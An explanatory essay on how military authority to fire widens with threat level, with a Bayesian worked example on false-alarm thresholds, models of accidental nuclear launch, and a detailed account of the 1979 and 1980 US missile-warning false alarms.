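# Automated systems whose authority widens with the threat level, and the escalation of false alarms

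## How permission to act is tied to the threat level

Threat-dependent authority means that a military system or its crew may take a wider range of actions as the threat level rises. The threat level, or posture, is the official or assumed degree of danger, and it also sets how ready forces are. Air-defence batteries, warships and nuclear forces all work this way to some degree. The arrangement is useful because a force that answers a real attack at peacetime speed may not survive it. But it also raises the question of whether a high threat level can turn a misclassification (a wrong label on a detected object or event, such as calling an airliner a fighter) into an attack, and whether that attack can then grow into a wider conflict.

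Suppose a radar picks up an aircraft 60 kilometres from an air base, about four minutes away at airliner speed. It is flying towards the base, has strayed from the published air corridor, and does not answer IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query to which an aircraft's equipment should reply with a code. On a quiet day the operator labels it "unknown", someone calls it on the emergency frequency, and perhaps a fighter goes up to look. The pilot turns out to have a broken transponder. Now suppose the same radar return appears in a week when missiles have already hit two neighbouring bases. The crew is at its consoles with the launchers ready, the battery commander no longer has to ask anyone for permission to fire, and their orders are to engage anything that nobody can show to be friendly.

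The events in both versions form a chain. A sensor detects something, and a person or computer labels it. The threat level determines what that label permits. A person or machine acts on the permission, and the other side then has to decide what the action meant. The chain can also loop back, because a shot fired in error may raise the threat level on both sides. Escalation is a rise in the scale or violence of a confrontation. In this case it would be between two sides, but it can also happen within one side, when an alarm puts more and more of a country's own forces on alert. Very little has to malfunction for any of this to happen, and in the example the only broken device is a transponder.

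### Readiness levels, warnings and weapons control

The best-known threat scale is the American DEFCON (Defense Condition), which runs from 5 (normal peacetime readiness) to 1 (imminent war). The Joint Chiefs of Staff introduced it in 1959. The Aviationist's *A Brief History of the DEFCON System* (2025) quotes a memo in which they called "a uniform system of progressive readiness" essential to directing the commands below them. Smithsonian Magazine traces the idea to miscommunication in an air-defence exercise called Top Hand, after which the United States and Canada agreed on the five levels. The Federation of American Scientists' *DEFCON DEFense CONdition* describes the levels as "phased increases in combat readiness", mainly for use between the Joint Chiefs and the heads of the large unified commands.

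DEFCON is a scale of readiness. Raising the level brings the force closer to firing but does not in itself entitle anyone to fire. Smithsonian Magazine explains that raising it sets off a series of scripted plans. During the worldwide DEFCON 3 alert of 1973, crews on Guam loaded B-52 bombers with nuclear weapons.

Air-defence units have their own scales, which are more closely tied to the decision to fire. The U.S. Army's *Short-Range Air Defense Operations* (2022), a field manual, sets out a colour code for warnings: white when an air or missile attack is improbable, yellow when it is probable, and red when it is imminent or under way. Regional and sector commanders may issue a higher warning than the theatre-wide one but never a lower one. This makes sense because the people nearest the border may see the attack first. But it also means that a regional commander's false alarm (a warning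 of attack when there is no attack) takes effect at once, while he needs agreement from above to go below the theatre-wide warning, even when he has good reason to.

American doctrine treats a change of warning colour as a reason for commanders to consider several actions, not as an automatic order to take one. One option is to change the weapons control status, which governs what a crew may shoot at. There are three statuses, and the aircraft with the broken transponder fares very differently under each.

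| Weapons control status | What the crew may fire at | The aircraft that does not answer IFF |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | Nothing, except in self-defence or on a higher authority's order | Safe unless it seems to be attacking |
| Tight (the normal status) | Targets identified as hostile | Safe unless someone labels it hostile |
| Free | Any target not positively identified as friendly | Exposed |

Moving from weapons tight to weapons free reverses the burden of proof. An airliner can then be shot down simply because it has not been identified as friendly, whereas under weapons tight it would have to be misidentified as hostile. Commanders can reduce this risk by declaring weapons free only for a particular area and period, or only against missiles.

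### Rules of engagement and self-defence

All these settings operate inside the rules of engagement, the orders stating when and against whom forces may use force. The rules are supposed to change with the level of danger. The *Operational Law Handbook 2020* (2020) says one of their purposes is to "act as a control mechanism for the transition from peacetime to combat operations". *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018) recounts that in April 1988 President Reagan allowed US warships in the Persian Gulf to fire on Iranian vessels caught attacking neutral merchant ships, when previously they could fire only to defend themselves. The U.S. Air Force's *Counterair Operations* (2019) observes that rules have also tended to tighten as recent conflicts wound down, and cautions that crews who get used to asking for approval may hesitate when they ought to act.

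The standing rules of engagement are permanent and underlie the rules for any particular mission. The American text dates from 2005, and the Department of Defense (2023) released it after a freedom-of-information request. Under it, unit commanders "always retain the inherent right and obligation to exercise unit self-defense" against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack, and hostile intent means signs that an attack is imminent, which may permit a crew to fire first. The standing rules are also permissive, so a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless someone higher up has restricted it or reserved it for approval. Widening a commander's authority therefore often means lifting restrictions that somebody added earlier.

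The standing rules excerpted in *Marine Corps Embassy Security Guards and other special security* also state that once the appropriate authority declares a force hostile, US units need not observe a hostile act or intent before engaging it. The decision to engage then depends on whether the object on the screen is labelled as part of that force.

Allies interpret hostile intent differently. Gaston (2017) found that most European countries, whose right of self-defence is rooted in domestic law, read it very narrowly, which limits what their soldiers can do about ambiguous threats. One British soldier told her this meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Two allied crews could watch the same track at the same threat level and only one of them would have permission to fire. Even the inherent right of self-defence has been restricted. After Patriot batteries shot down two friendly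 aircraft in 2003, the US Air Force took away their authority to fire even in self-defence.

### Manual, semi-automatic and automatic fire

Rules determine what a crew may do, and the firing mode determines how much of it the crew does itself. In manual fire, a human picks the target and launches. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience, describes two modes that are more automated in Patriot, the American surface-to-air missile system. In semi-automatic mode, the computer supports the engagement, but an operator must authorise it. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it. If the operator is distracted, the system therefore holds fire in semi-automatic mode but fires in automatic mode.

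An engineer at one of the main contractors told Hawley that the control logic for Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an anti-missile system of the early 1970s built to intercept the opening salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded and ambiguous airspace where targets are far easier to misidentify. When the Army first fielded Patriot in the 1980s, it advised crews to leave the automatic mode off. Crews turned it on in the 1991 Gulf War because Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles arrived too fast for a human to work through each step.

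That switch gives a machine threat-dependent authority. It is also a form of delegation, which means passing the right to decide from a higher command to a lower one, or to a machine. Patriot's version is crude because the automatic mode is nearly all-or-nothing and gives operators few chances to steer it. The law requires systems like this to remain under "positive human control", but Hawley complains that nobody has ever clearly defined that requirement.

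### Two routes to a wider authority, and what widens

Authority to act can widen across a whole area or against a single object. A commander widens it for every crew and against every track in the area by raising the warning level, declaring weapons free or loosening the rules of engagement. The commander is usually looking at more than one radar screen when making this decision, which stays in force until someone reverses it.

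A crew's authority widens against a single object when the crew concludes that its track shows hostile intent. The right of self-defence then applies immediately, even in peacetime, without a change in the threat level or a call to headquarters. This authority depends on a label that may be only seconds old and that a computer often supplies. Patriot batteries and warships with Aegis, the US Navy's radar and missile-control system, can identify tracks automatically, which reduces the crew's work but carries an acknowledged risk of firing on friends or civilians. A crew may also presume an aircraft hostile because it broke the airspace rules or is flying in formation with an aircraft already labelled hostile.

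A mistaken rise in the threat level makes every unidentified aircraft in the area somewhat less safe, while a mistaken label endangers one aircraft but can do so at any time. The two errors are more worrying together, because a crew that already expects an attack can easily interpret whatever an ambiguous track does next as part of one.

"Wider authority" also covers several changes that a commander could make separately. One is who can give permission to engage. This is normally the area air defence commander, who runs air defence for a whole theatre, but the U.S. Army allows the authority to pass down as far as the leader of a single air-defence team. Under the U.S. Air Force's *Point Defense of Air Bases* (2025), the area commander sets the conditions and limits for such delegation "based upon the threat level and the complexity of engagements".

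The threat level can also change the decision threshold, which is the strength of evidence a crew needs before it acts. Under American doctrine, a commander may have to accept weaker identification in a mass raid, when many aircraft and cruise missiles come in at once, perhaps carrying weapons of mass destruction. This leads to more fratricide (mistaken attacks on one's own or allied forces) but makes it less likely that an attacker gets through. How far the threshold should fall can partly be calculated.

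A higher threat level also leaves less time for checking. In the U.S. Army's local warning code, a threat within 30 kilometres of a division's area is generally a "lookout", which leaves time to react. Within 15 kilometres it becomes "dynamite", and the response is immediate. A jet flies from one threshold to the other in about a minute. Finally, a higher level may release more weapons, as it did with the bombs on Guam.

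These changes can be made separately. A commander who fears surprise can put crews on the shortest notice and still keep weapons tight, which gains minutes without lowering the standard of evidence. US joint forces already separate the authority to commit, meaning to send up a fighter or have a battery track a target, from the authority to engage the target. As a conflict develops, the joint commander may delegate the authority to commit but keep the authority to engage, so that a junior headquarters does not escalate by accident.

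### Why forces build it this way

Much of the case for widening authority rests on how little time there is to stop a missile. The United States would have "30 minutes or less" to respond to an intercontinental missile, according to the Heritage Foundation's *2023 Index of U.S. Military Strength* (2022). In that time the defence must detect and track the missile, work out a firing solution and hit it, ideally with enough time left to try again. Shorter-range missiles allow less time. Getting approval through a chain of command that is adequate for a stray aircraft can take up a missile's whole flight time.

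The U.S. Army (2020) plans for what it calls a complex integrated attack, in which ballistic missiles, cruise missiles, drones and rockets arrive almost together from different directions, heights and ranges. If a senior officer had to approve each shot, the defense would be delayed, and an attacker could plan on that delay. The United States therefore assigns authority to fire according to the type of target. The lowest-level crews may hold it for drones and cruise missiles, and missile batteries for ballistic missiles, while for aircraft it normally stays at sector command or above. This seems sensible because ballistic missiles carry no passengers, but it also means that if a computer mistakes an aircraft for a missile, fewer people have to agree before someone fires at it.

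Commanders may also be dead or cut off. When a U.S. Army battery loses all communication with its headquarters, it switches to "autonomous" operation, which here means that the human crew decides alone under the last rules it received. This is predelegation, in which authority is delegated in advance and takes effect if stated conditions are met. Without it, an enemy could disable the defence by destroying one headquarters. But communications also fail for ordinary reasons, and a crew that loses contact may be unable to tell an equipment fault from the start of a war.

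Forces need a sliding scale because they can't stay at maximum readiness under loose rules all the time. Crews tire, equipment needs maintenance, and a weapons-free order over a working airport would sooner or later kill a planeload of travellers. Permanently strict rules would also get people killed, whenever a crew had to wait for permission while a real attack came in. The main danger under strict rules is a missed attack, one that nobody recognises in time. Looser rules don't always prevent this. In 1987 an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark and killed 37 sailors, although the rules in force allowed the ship to defend itself. A sliding scale lets a force be strict on most days and quick on the few days when speed matters, provided the level rises when attacks really are more likely. If a false alarm raises the level, the force applies looser rules to every later track, with no attack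 for the extra speed to stop.

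## How a raised threat level changes the rate of false alarms

*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (Varshney and Varshney, 2008) sets out a standard statistical rule for minimizing the average harm from false alarms and missed attacks. The rule supports requiring less evidence for an alarm when danger rises. It can also be used to calculate how much harm this does when the danger only seemed to rise.

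### The rule for acting on uncertain evidence

The rule needs a base rate, p, the share of all detected objects or events that are attacks. It also needs a likelihood ratio, L, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the track is hostile than if it is harmless. If 90% of attackers and 1% of airliners fail to answer IFF, silence has a likelihood ratio of 90. The rule also needs the harm from acting on a false alarm, C_FA, and the harm from missing an attack, C_MA.

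Before any evidence comes in, the odds that a track is hostile are p to 1 − p. Bayes's theorem says to multiply those odds by L. The expected cost of firing is the chance that the track is harmless times C_FA, and the expected cost of holding fire is the chance that it is hostile times C_MA. Firing is therefore the cheaper choice when the updated odds exceed C_FA / C_MA, which is the same as saying:

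L > ((1 − p) / p) × (C_FA / C_MA)

If firing on a harmless track and failing to fire on a hostile one are equally bad, the crew should fire whenever the track is more likely hostile than not. That standard is the same on a quiet day and in a crisis, but weaker evidence can meet it in a crisis. If 1 in 10,000 tracks is hostile on a quiet day, the evidence has to favour "hostile" by more than 9,999 to 1. If 1 in 100 is hostile in a crisis, anything over 99 to 1 is enough. A crew can feel equally sure on both days, but in the crisis much more of its confidence comes from the threat level rather than the track.

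The harm each kind of error would do matters as much as the base rate. Suppose a commander decides that a missed attack would be 100 times worse than a false engagement, perhaps because the incoming missile may carry a nuclear warhead. The required evidence is then a hundredth of what it would be if the two errors were equally bad, as if attacks had become about 100 times more common, even though nobody thinks they have. For nuclear retaliation, a false alarm can be the worse error, because acting on one starts a nuclear war, whereas a country with missile submarines at sea can miss the start of an attack and still retaliate. A 50% chance of an attack would then be far too low to justify a launch.

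### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A computer scores each track for how threatening it looks. The scores of harmless tracks follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and those of hostile tracks follow the same curve with mean 3. Assume that firing on a harmless track is as bad as failing to fire on a hostile one. A hostile track is e^(3x − 4.5) times as likely as a harmless one to get a score of x. If p is the probability that a track is hostile, the crew should therefore fire at any track that scores above 1.5 + ln((1 − p)/p)/3. The table gives the results for 10,000 tracks.

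| Real base rate | Base rate the crew assumes | Threshold score | Harmless tracks fired at | Attackers caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.57 | 0.024 | 0.06 of 1 (6%) |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 12 | 49 of 100 (49%) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 3.03 | 12 | 0.49 of 1 (49%) |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 4.57 | 0.024 | 6 of 100 (6%) |

The calm-day threshold in the first row lets 94% of attackers through. That is reasonable when only one track in 10,000 is an attacker, because catching it more reliably would mean firing at many more harmless aircraft. When attacks really do become 100 times more common, lowering the threshold is right because total errors fall from 94 to about 63. Keeping the old threshold (last row) means missing 94 attackers, while lowering it means missing 51 and firing at 12 harmless tracks.

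The third row shows the false crisis. There are still 12 false engagements, but now only half a real one. The crew would think a track scoring exactly 3.03 had a 50% chance of being hostile, when the real chance is about 1 in 100. They couldn't detect the error from the screen, because the scores and the threshold are the same as in a real crisis.

When a commander isn't sure which row applies, the right base rate for a single track is the average of the possible rates, weighted by how likely each is. Say there is a 10% chance that the danger has risen to 1 in 100 and a 90% chance that nothing has changed. The average is about 1 in 900, the threshold is 3.77, and the crew fires at 0.8 harmless tracks in 10,000 while catching 22% of attackers. So a suspicion justifies loosening the threshold somewhat, but much less than a confirmed rise in danger would.

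Real threat scales have only a few levels, and this coarseness makes decisions worse. Varshney and Varshney studied decision-makers who can't keep a separate base rate for every case and have to sort cases into a few categories. Their example is a referee who thinks of players as more or less dirty and judges an ambiguous tackle accordingly. They prove that using any base rate other than the true one raises the average loss from errors, and that having more categories never makes the best achievable result worse. An air-defence warning of "red" is similarly coarse. It covers both a fast, low track coming from enemy territory and a slow one climbing out of a civilian airport, although the first is far more likely to be hostile.

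Using one threshold for all threat levels would avoid this problem, but attacks are so rare in peacetime that a threshold that ignores the base rate is unusable. Statisticians can choose a single threshold with a method called minimax, which *Optimal Grouping for Group Minimax Hypothesis Testing* (2013) describes as choosing the setting whose worst case is least bad. In the example above, that setting is a score of 1.5, which catches 93% of attackers but also fires at about 668 of every 10,000 harmless tracks.

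A better sensor helps more than any choice of threshold. Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a US Naval Postgraduate School thesis, observes that nobody can lower one kind of error without raising the other, which is true for a given sensor. But if a better sensor raised the average for hostile tracks from 3 to 5 in the example, a crew in a false crisis would fire at 3 harmless tracks instead of 12, and in a real one would catch 94% of attackers. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) reports the hope that AI could similarly reduce both errors in nuclear early warning, and the pessimists' reply that automated systems have failed before.

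### How well anyone can estimate the danger

The worked example takes the base rate as known. In practice someone has to estimate it, usually from very little evidence, because no country has a long record of nuclear attacks. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* warns that such estimates may be "fuzzy" and asks how far they should guide such a high-stakes decision. *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning* calls any assignment of warning subjective.

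*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) analysed more than 60,000 assessments of uncertainty by about 2,000 national security officials from NATO allies and partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident and especially prone to false positives. If the same bias affects judgments of the threat level, which the study didn't test directly, the situation in the third row of the table will occur more often than the evidence justifies. Two minutes of training significantly improved the officials' performance.

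The estimated probability of an attack should be able to fall as well as rise. The model in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018) revises this probability repeatedly as signals arrive, and it treats the timing of a warning as a balance between a false alert and a missed one. In a model like this, a quiet period is also evidence. If 1 track in 100 were hostile, a run of 300 tracks without an attacker would happen only about 5% of the time. A crew that has seen such a run has good reason to doubt the crisis estimate, but a threat level that stays up until someone lowers it does not reflect this evidence. The reasoning assumes that attackers turn up at random, and an enemy holding back its forces for a single attack would also produce a long quiet period.

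### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the odds of an attack are 1 to 10,000 and a satellite then reports a launch. Such a report is 100 times as likely if there is an attack as if there isn't, so the odds become 1 to 100. Headquarters raises the threat level because of the report. An officer further down the chain now starts from odds of 1 to 100, looks at the same report and multiplies by 100 again. The officer gets about even odds because the report has been counted twice.

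A separate radar report of equal strength would have justified even odds. To tell the two situations apart, the officer has to know why the threat level went up, which a colour or a DEFCON number doesn't show.

Engineers who build sensor networks know this problem well. *Decentralized Gaussian Mixture Fusion through Unified Quotient Approximations* (2019) calls it "rumor propagation" or data incest, and explains that the same information can reach a point by several paths and be treated as new each time. *Distributed Consistent Multi-Robot Semantic Localization and Mapping* (2020) covers the case closest to a mistaken label, in which robots pool their measurements to decide what class an object belongs to. Counting a shared measurement more than once makes the class it favours seem increasingly probable and the others less probable, so if the measurement was wrong, the robots become more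 confident in the wrong class.

The exact solution is to record where each piece of information came from and subtract whatever two estimates have in common. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, recommends that sensors send only what is new in each measurement, where possible, instead of their full updated estimates. Similarly, an air-defence headquarters would send the reason for a new threat level along with the level. This would be easy when the reason is a single satellite report, but much harder when it is a general impression built up from dozens of intelligence reports, some of which may have drawn on the same satellite.

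### Tension as a vote for attack

Blair's *The Logic of Accidental Nuclear War* (1993) describes a real system in which a raised threat level could count as evidence of an attack. NORAD, the US-Canadian command that assesses missile warnings, in effect gave equal weight to infrared satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, according to Blair as quoted in the *Appendix and Supplement* to a risk model by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013). Positive signs from any two were enough for a high-confidence assessment. Blair saw the danger that high tension would count as one positive sign, so that a false alarm from a single sensor would be enough to complete the pair.

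Barrett and colleagues compare the strategic intelligence to a Bayesian prior, the odds of an attack before the sensor data arrive. Including it is reasonable, since an alarm during a confrontation is more likely to be genuine. But giving it as much weight as radar data is a mistake, because a crisis may last a month while a warning concerns the next half hour, and even in a bad month almost every half hour passes without an attack.

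As a rough estimate, if a single type of sensor produces one serious false alarm a year (about the rate Marsh took from NORAD's records), a 30-day crisis produces 0.08 false alarms on average. If the chance of a nuclear attack during that month is 1%, and the sensors would catch any real attack, an alarm is still false about nine times in ten. The chance of attack would have to be around 8% before an alarm was as likely to be real as false. Few people would put the chance that high in most crises, and the consequences of a mistaken launch call for far better than even odds anyway.

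Blair also found that NORAD was prepared, in a nuclear crisis, to treat an unexplained sensor outage as a positive sign of attack, because saboteurs or jamming might have caused it. The likelihood ratio of an outage depends on how often sensors fail for ordinary reasons, and if they fail often, one more failure is weak evidence. According to Barrett and colleagues, in a crisis one positive indication from a sensor was enough for high confidence. Under these two rules, a single broken sensor could in principle have produced high confidence of an attack.

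### Models of accidental launch

Marsh calculated the effect of requiring a second kind of sensor by comparing launch-on-warning, which allows retaliation when either satellites or radars report an attack, with launch-under-attack, which requires reports from both. Under launch-on-warning, she calculated that the average wait for an accidental war would be at least one year. This figure assumes that the President believes every serious false alarm, so the real wait would be longer.

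For launch-under-attack, she asked how often two false alarms would overlap for at least three minutes, the shortest time in which the United States could carry out a launch order. If false alarms arrive at random, once a year on average, the chance that a second follows the first within 27 minutes is 27 divided by the number of minutes in a year, or 0.000051. The average wait for such an overlap is then more than 19,000 years. She thought the true wait would be even longer, because her calculation counted two failures of the same kind of sensor as confirmation.

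Waiting for a second sensor takes time, however. In Marsh's timeline for a missile fired from a submarine, confirmation arrives between 5.5 and 9.5 minutes after launch, which leaves the President 2.5 minutes to decide in the best case and none in the worst. This lack of time is the main argument for accepting one sensor in a crisis, and the 19,000-year figure doesn't address it.

Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986), in *Accidental Nuclear War*, estimated that if both superpowers adopted launch-on-warning under pressure, there would be about a 50% chance of a false alarm severe enough to trigger an attack during a lengthy crisis. Marsh's rate of one alarm a year gives only about 8% for a 30-day crisis. Much of the gap probably comes from what counts as a false alarm. Marsh had criticised an earlier model by Sennott and Crissey for counting every conference that officers called to look at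 a possible threat, and for assuming that retaliation follows automatically if they can't resolve it in time. She counted only the alarms that reached the next level of conference.

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) includes the change of threshold in its model. It assumes that the United States and Russia require two types of sensor in calm periods and one in a crisis, but notes that analysts dispute whether either country does this and that planners may be cultivating the uncertainty. The model estimates the annual probability of an inadvertent nuclear war from the rate of false alarms, the time available to resolve them and the chance that leaders launch. The mean estimate is 2%, the median is 0.9% and the 90% range is 0.02% to 7%.

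About half of that average risk arises during crises. Under the model's assumptions, a crisis occurs only roughly once every few decades and lasts 13 to 30 days, which averages about half a day of crisis per year. Each day of crisis is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a day of calm.

That ratio is much less credible than the direction of the effect. The average figures imply that about a third of all crises would end in a mistaken launch, mainly because of an assumption about leaders. No leader has ever faced a top-level false warning in a crisis, so the model gives equal weight to every probability of launching from 0 to 1, which averages one in two. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that such assumptions probably overstate some of the probabilities and that the model omits many possible failures. They say readers should give more weight to ranges and trends than to particular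 values.

### Stress, shared failures and deception

All these calculations assume that the crisis doesn't affect the people reading the sensors. Marsh partly allowed for stress by considering six minutes instead of three to carry out a launch order, to cover "shock, confusion, dismay, denial". Stress may also change what a crew sees. Suppose a frightened crew in the worked example reads every harmless track as one point more threatening than it is. False engagements per 10,000 tracks then rise from almost none to about 2 with the calm-day threshold, and from 12 to about 210 with the crisis threshold. A lowered threshold leaves a smaller margin for every other kind of error, and those errors are most likely during a crisis.

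Marsh's figure of 19,000 years also depends on the two sensor types failing independently. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NC3 Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 analysis by Carter, who thought it very unlikely that redundant sensors would give false reports at the same time unless they shared a way of failing, such as a common computer or communications line. If 1 false alarm in 100 came from a fault that affected both types at once, Marsh's average wait would drop from more than 19,000 years to about 100 years.

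Modern tracking software has the same weakness. *Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) simulated merging drone tracks from several sensors, holding each sensor's accuracy fixed while making their errors more alike. The method that treated the errors as independent grew steadily more overconfident. A more cautious method, which makes no assumption about how the errors are related, did not, although its stated margins of error were wider than necessary.

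Deception is harder to put into a formula because the enemy partly controls the base rate. An attacker who knows that defenders demand overwhelming evidence in calm periods has a reason to strike during one. War on the Rocks' *Bolt Out of the Blue* argues that American planners presume a slow build-up to war, and that this has made training for a surprise first strike complacent. An enemy could also stage false alarms until the watch officers stopped believing them. In a crisis, it becomes easier for anyone to provoke a mistaken shot, because they have to fake a score of only 3.03 instead of 4.57.

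## Actions triggered by upgrading an alarm: American missile warning in 1979 and 1980

The models of accidental launch deal with whether a false alarm leads to a launch order. American false alarms could also trigger other actions before that point. Between November 1979 and June 1980, they sent bomber crews running to their aircraft and put a flying command post in the air. The government has since declassified enough records to work out, for most of these actions, whether somebody took them because of what a screen showed or because of the level of the emergency conference call in progress.

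### Four command posts and three conferences

After two false alarms in one week of June 1980, the chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee asked two of its members, Hart and Goldwater, to investigate. Their report, *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), described a system with four command posts. NORAD's was in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based nuclear missiles, had its own in Nebraska. The other two were the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and its alternate in Maryland.

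Satellites would normally detect a launch first, from the heat of the rocket motor. Radars would then track the missile, so a real attack should be detected by two different physical methods. The satellites and the coastal PAVE PAWS radars, which watched for missiles from submarines, sent their data straight to all four command posts. The other radars reported only to NORAD, which analysed all the data and passed its results to the other three posts. An officer at SAC could therefore compare two displays of a submarine attack, one fed directly by the sensors and the other by NORAD.

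When the data looked threatening or ambiguous, the command posts joined a conference call. There were three levels.

| Conference | Who joins | What it is for | How often, January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile Display | Duty officers at the command posts | Evaluating the data | 3,703 routine, 147 about possible threats |
| Threat Assessment | More senior people, such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Judging the threat and taking first steps to help forces survive | 4 |
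| Missile Attack | All senior officials, including the President | Responding to an attack | Never |

In 1979 there were 1,544 routine display conferences and 78 conferences about possible threats to North America. In the first half of 1980 alone there were 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The rate of routine conferences nearly tripled, and Hart and Goldwater don't explain why. The satellites have to be sensitive enough not to miss a launch, so they also react to other sources of heat. Officers also called routine conferences when someone repositioned a sensor in a way that might produce odd data. Nearly all events went no further than a routine conference. Conferences about possible threats took place every three or four days, and there was one threat assessment for every 37 of them.

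Members of the threat assessment conference determine what the threat is and also direct "preliminary steps to enhance force survivability". Convening it just to learn more about the threat therefore also starts forces moving.

Officers could decline to escalate. On 3 October 1979, a West Coast radar produced a high-confidence warning that a submarine-launched missile would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) told his superior Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, about the 4 a.m. threat assessment call that followed. Technically, the Pentagon duty officer should then have convened another emergency call that included Brzezinski and the Secretary of Defense. The officer considered this but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. The radar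 had detected a rocket body falling out of orbit.

### 9 November 1979

Five weeks later, a simulated attack appeared on NORAD's live displays. Harold Brown, the Secretary of Defense, explained the episode to Carter in a report, which Odom (1979) forwarded to Brzezinski in *NORAD False Alarm*. The screens showed a mass raid, including more than 200 missiles from submarines. NORAD's staff couldn't tell at first that the raid wasn't real and began the alerting procedures for a mass raid, while an officer at the Pentagon convened a threat assessment conference.

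Within a minute, officers at SAC and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real attack could not have produced, and NORAD began to notice them at about the same time. Its satellites were working normally and had detected no launches, and its radars were tracking no missiles. By Brown's account, it took less than six minutes from the first alarm to establish conclusively that there was no attack.

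In that time ten fighters took off, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified papers with commentary. The National Emergency Airborne Command Post, the aircraft from which a President would direct a nuclear war, also took off, but without the President or the Secretary of Defense on board.

Kimball (2019) writes that bomber and missile forces also went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had moved and no nuclear force had raised its alert. The State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the U.S. Mission* (1979), a cable for briefing NATO allies, supports Brown's account. The cable is imperfect evidence, since it was meant to reassure and it attributed the fighters' takeoff to an earlier alert that never happened. Still, Brown was writing privately to the President about something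 many officers had seen, so his version is probably right. By June 1980, SAC's controllers had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of an attack. If Brown is right, they either had more discretion in November 1979 or exceeded their authority by not alerting the bombers.

The 1979 false alarm occurred while NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed into the live display. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* repeats the usual story that a technician put a training tape into the wrong computer, but the National Security Archive calls that story a distortion. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier recommended a separate computer for such tests, but its superiors turned the request down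 for lack of funds.

According to a separate National Security Archive headline, NORAD concluded that an "attack was underway" eight minutes after the screens showed 1,400 missiles. An Air Force history entry, *November 9, 1979*, also gives eight minutes, but as the time NORAD took to conclude that *no* attack was under way. The Air Force version is much more plausible, and the headline probably left out a "no" by mistake. By the eighth minute, officers had known about the anomalies for seven minutes, and Brown and the State Department both report that the false alarm was settled within six. If NORAD had concluded that an attack had begun, it should also have gone straight to a missile attack conference, but nobody convened one.

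### 3 June 1980

The next fault first appeared briefly on 28 May 1980, when SAC's screen showed 2,020 incoming missiles for six seconds and the alternate command center's screen showed 9,000. These numbers come from the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another report from Brown to Carter. Nobody took any alert action, and NORAD began investigating.

On 3 June the false numbers lasted half an hour. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the sequence from Brown's report, the senators' report and a NORAD chronology, *3/6 June False Indications*. The sources sometimes differ by a minute. The times below are Podvig's, in Eastern Daylight Time.

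At 2:25 a.m. SAC's display showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. By the senators' account, SAC's staff called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. At 2:27 SAC's duty controller sounded the alarm anyway, and the crews of the bombers and tankers on alert ran to their aircraft and started the engines. At 2:28 NORAD reported that none of its sensors had detected anything. SAC's display cleared, and at about 2:29 the crews received orders to shut down their engines but stay on board.

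At 2:31 SAC's display filled up again, now with 2,020 intercontinental missiles. At 2:37 the Pentagon's display began to show 200 submarine-launched missiles, and two minutes later the duty officer there convened a missile display conference. Shortly afterwards the display showed 220 intercontinental missiles as having already landed, but people in the Pentagon could tell from their own surroundings that this was false.

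NORAD assessed the data as false at 2:40, and according to Hart and Goldwater, all four command posts were convinced of this by then. At 2:49 the Pentagon's duty officer nevertheless upgraded the call to a threat assessment conference, and because of the upgrade Pacific Command launched its own airborne command post. NORAD's chronology puts the launch at 2:51. The senators put the takeoff after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, which he did formally at 2:54. Both can be true if 2:51 was when the order went out. Either way, the aircraft took off more than ten minutes after NORAD had judged the alarm false, and it stayed up for several hours. The conference ended at 2:57, and SAC's alert ended a minute later.

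Senators Hart and Goldwater explain the upgrading of an alarm that everyone believed to be false "as a way of terminating the incident" and making sure that everybody knew there was no threat. Podvig thinks this is far too generous, since NORAD had already said no at least twice and nobody has explained why that wasn't enough. The senators' explanation is believable as a motive, because a duty officer who wants a definitive end to a confusing half hour may well call in more authority. But the next alarm showed that the upgrade wasn't necessary.

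### The repeat on 6 June and the failed chip

After 3 June, NORAD installed a software trap to catch the error and returned its computers to the same configuration, hoping to reproduce the error. It recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, but the trap did not catch it. SAC's display showed 2,000 intercontinental missiles, the Pentagon's showed 6, and the alternate center's showed 2,020. SAC sounded the alarm within two minutes, and its crews started their engines again.

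This time the Pentagon convened a missile display conference but no higher-level one. NORAD gave its formal "no" about three and a half minutes after the first false display, and the conference closed half a minute later. False numbers kept appearing for another ten minutes. SAC didn't end its alert until thirteen minutes after the conference closed.

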